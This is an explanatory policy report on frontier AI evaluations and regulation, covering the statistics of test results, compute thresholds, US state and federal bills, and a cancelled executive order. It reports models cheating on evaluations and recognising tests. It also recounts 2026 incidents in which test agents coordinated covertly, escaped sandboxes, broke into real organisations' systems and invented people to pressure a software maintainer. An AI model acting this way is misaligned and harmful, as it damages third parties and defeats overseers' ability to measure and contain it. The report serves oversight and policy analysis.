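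The international bodies probably learn at least as much from Britain's AISI as it learns from them, because AISI tests models, helps run the Safety Report's secretariat and coordinates the network.

The climate panel is a hopeful but limited precedent. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that work on climate and biodiversity shows how assessments can lead to collective action if they are scientifically credible and politically legitimate. The Safety Report gives its scientists a great deal of freedom but requires very little of governments. The UN panel has the backing of 117 countries, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers to test, voted against it.

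## How much can the tests tell a government?

A high score on a well-run test is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. The test may have too few tasks, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may behave differently once it is in use. In the summer of 2026, models under test attacked real organisations, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated that its models would behave so badly.

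### Sampling error

Suppose a model solves 14 of the 40 practice networks in the hypothetical cyber test, a score of 35%, and the government has set the threshold at 40%. The model's score is below the threshold, but it would probably get a different score on another 40 networks, because these are only a sample of the ones the testers could have built.

The standard error measures how much a score is likely to vary for this reason. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that gives √(0.35 × 0.65/40), or about 0.075. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from about 20% to 50%. Nobody can tell from this test whether the model is above or below the threshold.

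Adding tasks narrows the margin of error slowly. Testers would need 160 tasks to halve it, and about 350 to shrink it to the five points that separate 35% from 40%. The formula also treats the tasks as independent. If ten of the networks share the same weakness, the true margin is wider.

Some real tests are small. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's first cyber evaluations, in February 2025, used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. China's chatbot test samples at least 1,000 answers, so its margin of error is only about two percentage points around the 90% pass mark. Building 1,000 networks for a cyber test would be much harder than writing 1,000 questions for a chatbot.

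Even a score of zero leaves some doubt, because a model that can solve 7% of such networks would still fail all 40 about one time in 20. A 7% success rate would be enough for a criminal who can try hundreds of hospitals.

### Testers who get less out of a model than its users do

Estimates of sampling error don't account for testers failing to get the model's best performance. If they fail, adding tasks only makes their underestimate of its abilities more precise.

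How testers word a question can make a large difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Britain's AISI, found this in *EvalDetectBench*, which measured how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. Each model read transcripts of both kinds and answered questions about where they came from. An earlier study had chosen five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead searched for the questions that worked best on each model.

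One study scored 12 models by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Using fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Few readers of a test report would notice the choice to use fixed questions.

Safeguards can also hide what a model can do. When outside testers evaluated Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters stopped some of their prompts from reaching it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that some testers got a refusal, while in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A tester who counts refusals as failures is measuring the safeguards as well as the model, and someone who later gets around the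 safeguards may find the model much more capable than its score suggested.

### Models that cheat

Some models find shortcuts to the right answer, which makes their scores too high. NIST calls this cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers have set it up. In 2025, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, searched its old test records for cheating and found that some models had looked up answers online. Others had crashed a server when the task was to break in through a particular weakness.

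On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs. On two other tests, the rate was 0.3% or lower. Out of 40 tasks, 4.8% is about two, enough to raise a model's score from 14 to 16 and meet the 40% threshold.

Britain's AISI counted both attempted and successful cheating on its cyber tasks. All five models it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview tried in 7.8% of runs (ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026)). More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

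UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models asked afterwards about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time. Because asking was not much help, AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a result. They know of no successful cheating in their published scores, but they can't rule out undetected cheating.

A model that cheats on a test can make the result almost meaningless. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

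| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

If a government had set a threshold of 24 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the counting rule. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

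After its own review, CAISI took its coding tests offline, limited internet use in its cyber tests and rewrote unclear instructions. It also found that it had been running one well-known coding test with internet access while other testers ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the test's documentation was unclear about whether to allow it. An agreed testing standard could settle details like this, so that two institutes reporting scores on the same test have run it under the same conditions.

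### Models that recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. The 12 models in EvalDetectBench scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because testers are watching, or worse because its actions appear to have no real consequences. Either would make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves with real users. The problem is worst for tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But these tests can also mislead if a model does badly on purpose.

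So far, the evidence that this recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but with only "modest behavioral effects". Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, which proves that this is possible but not that models learn to do it without such training. They could make the model act normally again by adjusting its internal workings. A government tester would need access to those workings to do the same, and a developer may offer only an online connection.

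One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not have been reliable (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)). Declining was more useful than giving an unreliable pass. A law that required a pass or a fail would also need to let evaluators give no verdict.

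### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top and their scores are too close to tell apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model tests and found 29 of them highly saturated. The share was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though chance could explain that difference. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated.

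Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, which is relevant to the NSA's classified benchmark. But only four of the 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence.

Safety tests saturate too. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task, according to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, so the test can't show how much more the model can do. Anthropic had a similar problem earlier in 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its junior researchers. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

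Testers can write harder tasks. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, has a newer set of 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and neither solved any in the hardest group (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). These results clearly separate the two models, but the same formula as before gives Astra an interval of about 32% to 44%. Even with 226 tasks, a government could not tell whether Astra is above or below a 40% threshold.

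### Test tasks and real harm

Even a precise, honest score shows only how the model performs in the test. DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), two British government bodies that were trying out frontier models in cyber defence, wrote in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

A model's test results can vary greatly with the instructions and software it runs with. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer systems while working on a hacking task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Someone who saw only one of the two rates would either greatly overestimate the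 danger from the public product or miss the danger inside the company.

Anthropic had the opposite problem, because its pre-release tests were too reassuring. None of them included a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. After its models attacked real organisations in such exercises, Anthropic built a simulated version. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious even about these figures, because the new test is also a simulation. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low".

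### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in started with a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. Together they could do far more than any one could alone, so a test of a single agent would have understated the danger. One team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the behaviour was. The company's system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI found that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

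Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

At first, Anthropic saw these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything they saw was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been biased towards explanations that let them continue the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Investigators therefore can't rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something.

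The third case happened at AISI itself. In late July, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what a capable attacker could get from the models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting harm.

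Only some of these cases were escapes. ComplexDiscovery distinguishes models that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did, from models that misuse access they already have, as at AISI. Stronger barriers would help with the first problem, but the second requires clearer limits and someone to watch the model. ComplexDiscovery also reports that Irregular ran the test environments in the Anthropic incidents, one Meta incident and a separate incident involving OpenAI. A mistake at one testing firm can therefore affect several developers.

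Impossible or faulty tasks contributed to all three cases. AISI's instructions were sometimes wrong, which gave agents reason to think they couldn't finish without breaking the rules. But this is only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The testers have since changed how they work:

- AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access, is adding live monitoring that can block an action, and is introducing more checks that each task has a proper solution.
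- Anthropic requires outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to keep cyber tests offline by default, and to monitor the models continuously (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*).
- OpenAI requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is also reviewing how it agrees limits, internet access and stopping rules with outside testers, according to OpenAI (2026).

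In October, AISI also published guidance on gaps in testing during development. All this makes testing safer but can make it less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so an offline test may understate what they could do with a model. AISI hopes that finer control over which sites a model can reach will avoid most of this loss of realism. A testing institute now needs people who can contain a model as well as people who can write good tasks. Hiring both will be hard for CAISSI on its small budget.

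### What a positive result can establish

Most of these problems make a low score hard to trust but cast much less doubt on a high one, as long as someone has checked for cheating. Claude Mythos Preview failed most of its attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, but even one genuine success would have shown that it could carry out such an attack. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete an attack of this kind (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The British government then knew that more than one company had built a model with this ability.

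Tests had also given some warning of the summer's escapes. In a test reported in April, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try to get out of a sealed environment, and it succeeded, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Developers therefore had evidence that a frontier model could escape, but much less about whether one would do so without being told to.

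Developers have acted when tests found dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because of what it could do in hacking tests, and gave it only to vetted partners. When tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, OpenAI classed it as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections before releasing the model in September. OpenAI says these included monitoring for risky actions wherever Astra works as an agent, even in training and testing.

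Testing has also led to repairs. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got around the old one. OpenAI's runaway agents exposed a flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI reported it to that company. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour it missed, and it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But it could not identify a single cause, so it can't be sure it has fixed the problem.

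A high score is therefore a better reason for a government to act than a low score is for it to allow a model's release. Where to set the threshold is a separate question. In the Mythos Preview and Astra cases, the developers themselves decided what result was too dangerous and what to do about it.

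## By what steps does advice become a testing requirement?

Scientific advice becomes a testing requirement only when someone with legal power or money adopts it. A President can order an agency to act on it, developers can promise to follow it, and a standards agency can turn it into a published method. A legislature can write it into law, or a government department can refuse to buy products that don't comply with it. At each step, someone can change or drop the advice.

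The compute threshold of 10^26 operations has been through several of these steps. It started as a stopgap in an order that President Trump has since revoked, and it now determines which models the laws of California and New York cover. By the end of 2026, some of the most capable models were below it.

### Five routes

An executive order is usually the fastest route. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and red-team test results. It also told NIST to write guidelines for red-team testing. The President can reject advice before signing an order, the agency can change the advice while working out the details, and the next President can revoke the order. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order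 four months later. Trump's Executive Order 14409 also assigns testing to agencies, but developers can decline to take part.

Voluntary agreements need no legal authority. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later. The promises still had some effect on the law, because legislators could then require companies to do what they had already promised.

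A published standard gives everyone the same method to refer to. The best-known American example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress asked for in 2020 and NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance rather than a formal standard, and it divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who in the organisation is responsible for AI risks.
- **Map:** work out where people will use a system and whom it could harm.
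- **Measure:** test the system and keep track of the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and how.

NIST deliberately let users of its framework decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer worried about attacks on hospitals could follow the framework by choosing a hacking test, recording how it ran the test and acting on the result, but it would have to set the passing score itself.

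NIST can revise the framework, and the administration can tell it what to change. The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Other governments can give the framework legal force without NIST's involvement. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company accused of misusing AI has a defence if it found the problem through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI.

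Legislation is slower than an order but harder to undo. The main example, California's SB 53, began with expert advice. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy researchers, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a working group on frontier AI, which reported in June 2025. The following month, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) amended the bill to include more of the group's recommendations. One amendment required developers to disclose their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they consider a model dangerous.

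Legislators didn't keep everything. The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

Government purchasing is the fifth route. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December, the White House budget office told agencies how to put this into their contracts. It asked for documents about the model and a way for users to report problems, but it didn't set a required test score. The order concerns political bias rather than hacking or weapons, but an agency could use the same kind of contract to require a safety test. The budget office can withdraw its guidance at any time, and a developer can avoid the requirement by not selling to the government.

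### Where 10^26 came from

Executive Order 14110 used the amount of training computation to identify the largest models before anyone had tested them. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The second threshold is a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently knew that a fairly small model could be dangerous if it was trained on dangerous data.

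The order doesn't explain either number or name anyone who advised on them. Three months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had given 10^26 as an example of a threshold. Its authors included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then a member of PCAST, and Jade Leung, then at OpenAI and later the British prime minister's adviser on AI. The paper is a likely source of the number, although there is no public proof that the White House took it from there.

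In 2023, 10^26 operations was a threshold for future models. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order required the Commerce Department to replace this temporary threshold with better criteria and update them regularly. Commerce never finished doing so, but others were already using the number by the time Trump revoked the order.

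California's legislature put a compute threshold in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. His working group later concluded that compute was the most attractive cost-based threshold, but that it usually worked best combined with other measures.

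SB 53 follows that advice only in part. It keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so its main duties apply to developers that have crossed the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. The revenue test exempts small companies but doesn't address Newsom's objection, because a rich developer's smaller models are still below the compute threshold. Newsom still signed the bill in September 2025.

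| Document | Compute threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | The Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission |

The EU's negotiators agreed on their lower threshold, 10^25, in December 2023, and it is less rigid. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below it as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. The American state laws have no such procedure.

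### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
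| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

None of these laws contains a test with a passing score. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Developers must explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model.

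SB 53 also refers to outside standards loosely. A developer must describe how it builds national and international standards and industry best practice into its own framework. NIST's framework is an obvious one to use, but the law doesn't name it. Naming it would still not give developers a score to reach, because NIST hasn't set one.

SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes the wording of those frameworks legally important. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk but hadn't put those safeguards in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had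 misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

Precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in incident reporting. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force in July 2026, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that it did not cover the incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is also reportable, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI looked at the three states' definitions and found it "far from clear" that the break-in would trigger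 a report.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. But these laws exist partly for cases a company would prefer to keep quiet, and an escape that happens to hurt nobody is a useful warning.

Illinois's audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. Until 2028, though, the main checks on whether developers follow their frameworks will be state officials, whistleblowers and outside groups like the Midas Project.

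### Models below the threshold

By late 2026, the number was out of date. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

The way the laws count operations doesn't put these models over the threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to do things like write code. Anthropic's figure already includes that later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on X. Another commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest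 ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more operations.

Anthropic itself does not escape SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the threshold. It would still be a frontier developer and have to publish a framework. But the duties that apply to individual models cover only "frontier models", which the law defines by compute:

- The framework doesn't have to cover a model below 10^26.
- The developer doesn't have to publish a report when it releases one.
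- The law "encouraged, but not required" developers to report incidents involving such models, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

A Claude model could therefore be among the best in the world at hacking, and none of these duties would apply to it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models too, but it could stop. The law doesn't cover a developer at all if it has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, however capable its models are.

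New York's law uses the same compute threshold, so it does not cover models trained from scratch with less compute either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This was a sensible attempt to close one way around the threshold, but it would not have covered a small model trained well without distillation. Illinois wrote its law for the same developers, and it very likely has the same gap.

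A fixed compute threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same level of ability. A level that took 10^26 operations to reach in October 2023 would take 1/27 of that, or about 4 × 10^24, by October 2026. That is also below the EU's threshold, so the European Commission would have to designate such models individually.

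Lowering the number would bring more models under the law, including many that pose little danger. The added burden might be modest in California, where the revenue test would still exempt small companies from most of the duties. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions. Kaplan's figures are a good reason for the department to recommend a change, but the legislature can ignore the advice.

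Developers are discussing other measures for their own use. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Loss measures what training achieved, so better methods don't make it out of date in the same way. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, and two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

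### The Great American AI Act

A federal law could replace the state rules and give the government's own testers a larger role. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would raise the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to "nationwide standards" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that, in exchange, the bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

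The draft would give CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, a basis in statute, so the Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it at will. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years, about ten times the centre's current budget, although Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. Besides its existing work on evaluations and voluntary standards, the centre would:

- receive reports of serious incidents
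- license the private auditors who check large developers
- advise Congress each year, from 2028, on updating the definition of a frontier model

The director would also join White House discussions of AI policy and could send recommendations directly to OSTP and the National Security Council.

A large developer would have to give the private auditors access to the records, staff and systems they needed, but the centre would have no right to demand a model for testing. The auditors would therefore have more access than the government's testers. The centre could order an extra audit, for example after a serious incident, and refer problems to the Attorney General.

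Another clause bars governments from using information to regulate the company that shared it with the centre. This would encourage developers to cooperate, but it could stop a worrying test result from leading to a requirement. The clause is hard to reconcile with the centre's power to refer audit findings for enforcement, and a court might have to decide which takes precedence.

The idea of licensed auditors came from outside government. One of its inventors wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, that they had developed it a decade earlier with colleagues at Fathom, a non-profit. IAPP described the draft's audits as an expansion of those in Illinois. Auditors would check every six months whether a developer was obeying the law and its own framework, and whether the framework was good enough.

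To decide that, an auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. This is a value judgement about how much danger the public should accept, and the draft would leave much of it to private firms. Each firm would propose its own benchmarks when it applied for a licence, and expert panels could advise the centre on whether to grant the licence. The Commerce Secretary could also set risk thresholds by regulation. That power could have produced the first compulsory federal passing score for frontier models, but the draft does not require the Secretary to use it.

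The draft is stricter about incidents than California's law. It would make developers report any loss of control over a frontier model within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. But the draft keeps the 10^26 threshold, so it has the same gap for smaller models.

The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did not go far enough (McGuireWoods, 2026). The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

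### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced only the draft's frontier AI provisions, as a separate bill called the *FRONTIER Act*, on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, mentioned the escape in the announcement and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

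The new bill moves much of the testing centre's proposed authority to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license auditors and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Only "very large" ones, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would need deeper assessments by licensed auditors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. With that power, the government could act on a bad test result without resorting to export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June.

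The bill would require the under secretary to review the threshold of 10^26 operations at least every two years and take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can now build dangerous models with less compute. But the bill would allow the under secretary to raise the threshold, not lower it. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a capable model that used 5 × 10^25 operations.

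The bill, H.R. 9925, was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

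## How do governments weigh safety against innovation and competition?

Governments mostly weigh safety against innovation by political judgement, often in private and sometimes quickly. Tests can help estimate how dangerous a model is, but not how much delay is worth accepting to avoid the danger. In May 2026, President Trump called off signing an order on voluntary testing because he thought it might make America lose its lead over China. He signed nearly the same order 12 days later, after officials had cut the government's review from 90 days to 30.

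### When holding a model back is worthwhile

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a developer release a model now or delay the release. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if the developer releases a dangerous model unchecked, and *C* the loss from delaying a harmless one.

Releasing the model has an expected loss of *pL*. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the delay is wasted only if the model is harmless. Holding it back is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

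*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 50, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. The government should then hold back a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, even though it is probably harmless.

If a competitor's model would cause 80% of the harm anyway, holding back the first model prevents a loss of only 10. The cut-off therefore rises to 1/11, or about 9%, and the government should now release the model with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

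| Input | What evidence can help with | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger, *p* | Test results, past incidents | What counts as dangerous, how far to trust a low score |
| Loss, *L* | Damage from earlier attacks, the number of poorly protected systems | How to compare deaths with money, how much weight to give a rare catastrophe |
| Cost of delay, *C* | Lost sales, the time customers go without the model | Whose losses count, what a national lead is worth |
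| Rival's share of the harm | How far behind the rival is | What foreign companies and governments will do next |

Two officials could agree on every result in a test report and still disagree about releasing the model. If one of them expects a Chinese model to cause most of the harm anyway, more testing would not resolve their disagreement.

The formula also leaves out some useful choices, such as giving hospitals and banks early access, which reduces both the loss from a later release and the drawbacks of waiting.

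### The order that Trump declined to sign

Trump's order grew out of alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

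Officials then spent weeks arguing over who should test such models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep leading the testing, but the intelligence agencies also wanted the job. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers."

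The draft was much milder than Hassett's idea. It let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before trusted partners got them. The full text, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, already ruled out any mandatory licence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday, May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of them were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

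The most detailed account of what happened comes from the Politico reporters Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto adviser in late March, but he still co-chaired PCAST. Officials had gone through the order with him that week and believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to raise concerns, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff who were working on the order. He reportedly made three objections:

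- AI companies were already cooperating with the government.
- Federal reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.
- A voluntary system might one day become mandatory.

These objections come from unnamed officials, and Sacks did not respond to Politico. But a senior White House official and two other people gave similar accounts, so his role is fairly well established.

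Other explanations may also be partly true. Four people told Politico that the delay occurred partly because several chief executives could not come at short notice. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some later reports attributed the second remark to Sacks, but Axios did not.

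Axios also reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied pressing him to drop the order. PYMNTS, a business news site, quoted Musk as writing that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign."

### What changed by June 2

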